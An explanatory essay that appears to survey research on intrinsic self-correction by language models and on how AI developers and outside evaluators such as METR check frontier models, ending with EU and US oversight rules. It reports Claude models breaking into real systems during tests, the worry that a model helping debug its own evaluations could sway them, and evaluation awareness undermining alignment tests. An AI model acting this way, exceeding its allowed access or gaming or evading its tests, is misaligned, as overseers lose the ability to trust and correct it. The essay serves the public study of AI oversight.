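Users often ask a model to check its answer and fix any mistakes. Researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction* if the model gets no new information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that it could lower accuracy. GPT-4 got 95.5% of a set of school mathematics problems right at first, 91.5% after one round of self-correction, and 89% after two. When told which answers were wrong, so that it revised only those, it reached 97.5%.

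Simple arithmetic explains why review can do harm. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right at first, *r* the chance that the model repairs a wrong answer, and *s* the chance that it spoils a right one. Afterwards the share of right answers is

p − p × s + (1 − p) × r.

This is an improvement only if *r* ÷ *s* is greater than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A model that is right half the time has to repair wrong answers more readily than it spoils right ones. A model that is right 95.5% of the time has to be more than 21 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. An outside signal that reliably identifies the wrong answers reduces *s* to zero, so any repair is a gain.

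Programming tasks can provide such a signal, because a model can run its code and see whether it passes tests. The signal is only as good as the tests, though, and the model must not be able to edit them. *Intrinsic* gains are harder to find, and *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that they may depend on the task. For example, a model asked for a 14-line poem can count the lines and may notice that it wrote 13. But if it has misunderstood a physics problem, it may well repeat the misunderstanding when it reviews its answer.

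*Beyond Output Critique* (2026) tries to reduce this difficulty by having a model extract a general description of the task, then use it to guide the correction. Small models that give themselves poor feedback can use descriptions written by larger ones, so the help comes from outside the small model but still from an AI. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tests the limits of small models by giving them access to an oracle, a source of correct feedback. If a model cannot improve its answer even with an oracle's help, it could not have improved it alone.

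A model sometimes fails to correct its own errors even when it has the knowledge to do so. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in models' own unfinished answers and in text that appeared to come from a user. The 14 models, none of which were trained to reason at length, missed in their own answers an average of about two-thirds of the errors that they could correct in the user's text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89%.

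Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models err. The condition on *r* and *s* still applies to current models. As models improve, mistaken corrections become a bigger danger because there are more right answers that a correction could make wrong.

### Models that help to test models

Developers have begun to rely on models in their safety work. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access. Anthropic found the first three incidents after scanning about 141,000 *transcripts*, or records of what a model did.

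That scan used AI agents to search the transcripts, and it missed some in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missed transcripts, which included a fourth incident, in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that matched. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

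No team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts, so without Claude most of them would realistically have gone unread. Claude found all four known incidents again, but this is only modest evidence that it would have found any others, because a reader that missed one incident in five would still find all four 41% of the time. Claude could also overlook every case of a kind of misconduct that it does not recognise as misconduct. A sample read by people or by an unrelated model would be a better test.

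Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical document published in February 2026, said that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that evaluated it and analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure it. It did not think Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals of this kind, but expected the issue to matter more as models improved. Its confidence in Opus 4.6 came partly from tests of the model, so the model's help with testing could in principle have affected that confidence.

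Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". As with other self-checks, Claude's approval would be weak evidence that Claude is safe, but specific criticisms would give staff something to investigate. Anthropic was looking for evidence rather than proof, so this is not a case of the Löbian obstacle.

### What METR thought of Anthropic's risk reports

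Anthropic published a first assessment of this kind in October 2025, as practice for future obligations. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR. METR has since reviewed several more reports and repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusion while finding fault with the argument for it.

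In February 2026, for example, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of staff who used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

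The August report covered models that Anthropic had by July 15, including an unreleased one called Model 2. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes to the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, such as an ability to do harm without anyone noticing, and very unlikely to have severe misaligned goals that tests had missed. It also argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if the models did misbehave.

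In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

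In March, METR (2026) had raised the concern that *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, might weaken Anthropic's alignment tests. Suppose an aligned model always passes, while a misaligned one recognises 90% of tests and passes those, but fails half of the rest. The misaligned model then passes 95% of the time, so a pass favours alignment by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05. Anthropic's August report lists evaluation awareness among its limitations.

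An argument that models are too weak to do much harm becomes less convincing with each new model. It also requires a test that the models fail. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities because the tasks were not hard enough. METR judged it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

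Jurkovic and colleagues saw a version of the August report that included examples withheld from the public. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the published report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if everything in that report was accurate.

### The speed of research

Anthropic's safety policy also has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In August the company said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, so the models had not reached the threshold, though it was less sure of this than before. In November METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

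This time METR had much more information. Its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase. This does not show that all research was going twice as fast, because models are easiest to train and measure on well-specified tasks.

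Five days later Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The threshold covers both, so the filing did not settle whether the July models had already crossed it. The disagreement about July is still the clearest case in which an outside reviewer with access to the company's data reached a less reassuring conclusion than the company had published.

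### How independent is METR?

Anthropic decides how much METR can see. For the October review, it could also veto publication or redact any part of the text, though it did neither. METR changed only minor wording and some details of method in response to Anthropic's comments. If a company vetoed every unfavourable review, the public would see only the favourable ones, and they would mean little. The sharp criticism in METR's published reviews is some evidence that Anthropic was not doing this.

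The terms for the November study were better. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the redactions affected the findings. METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

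That reason may be sincere, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for speeding it up would add to the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and the public cannot tell how many redactions were necessary. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgment as well as its honesty. Redaction can be less damaging. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where METR noted it.

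Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre alongside some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to regulators' officials stationed inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

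The financial ties are harder to assess. METR says AI companies have given it access to models and *tokens*, the units in which they sell use of a model. It also relies on their cooperation for its most important work. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not own shares in, or depend on, a company they evaluate. But a reviewer that owns no shares can still worry that a company won't let it do another review after a harsh report. Gujarat's reform addressed this worry by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, but neither safeguard applies here.

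In its November review, METR questioned Anthropic's conclusion on an important point despite these ties. One disagreement cannot rule out that the ties affect less clear-cut judgments or what METR chooses to investigate.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that "auditing" is the right word for this work yet. Companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, would rather have evaluators gather new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. By this standard, the redactions make the November study much less useful to outsiders than it was to METR.

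### The developers' case for testing themselves

Anthropic's main argument for controlling access is that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help criminals and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to use outside evaluators, but the company still has to decide what they can safely see and publish.

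Developers can also test far more than outsiders can. METR used 38 tasks to test Mythos 5, while Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's staff see a model during training and can stop using it the same day if something goes wrong. An outside team with a few weeks and a limited interface may miss problems that the developer's engineers would recognise at once.

These are good reasons for a developer to test its models thoroughly, but not for relying on its tests alone. Anthropic found its overlooked transcripts because it had to prepare material for an outsider, and METR's estimate of the speed of research required both the company's data and a team that was free to interpret it differently. As with managers who report weak controls, a developer's admission that its models have misbehaved is also easier to believe than its assurance that they are safe.

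### Who has to check under European and American rules?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a *conformity assessment* for AI systems it classes as high-risk, to establish that they meet its requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, may sometimes do the assessment itself. In other cases it must use a *notified body*, an outside organisation approved by a national authority.

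| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification, that fully follow official European standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems for which such standards are missing or not fully applied | A notified body |
| AI in products that other laws already regulate, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

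A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore certify that software without an outside check. It must examine its own quality system and technical documents, then sign a declaration that the software conforms. It can also decide that a listed system is not high-risk if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task, but it must document its reasons. Authorities can inspect systems later and impose penalties. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

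General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT have separate rules. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them for serious risks, but the Act does not require them to use a notified body. The Commission can run its own evaluations or appoint independent experts to do so. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 goes further and asks developers to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

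The United States relies on a voluntary agreement. In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By Anthropic's account, they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.
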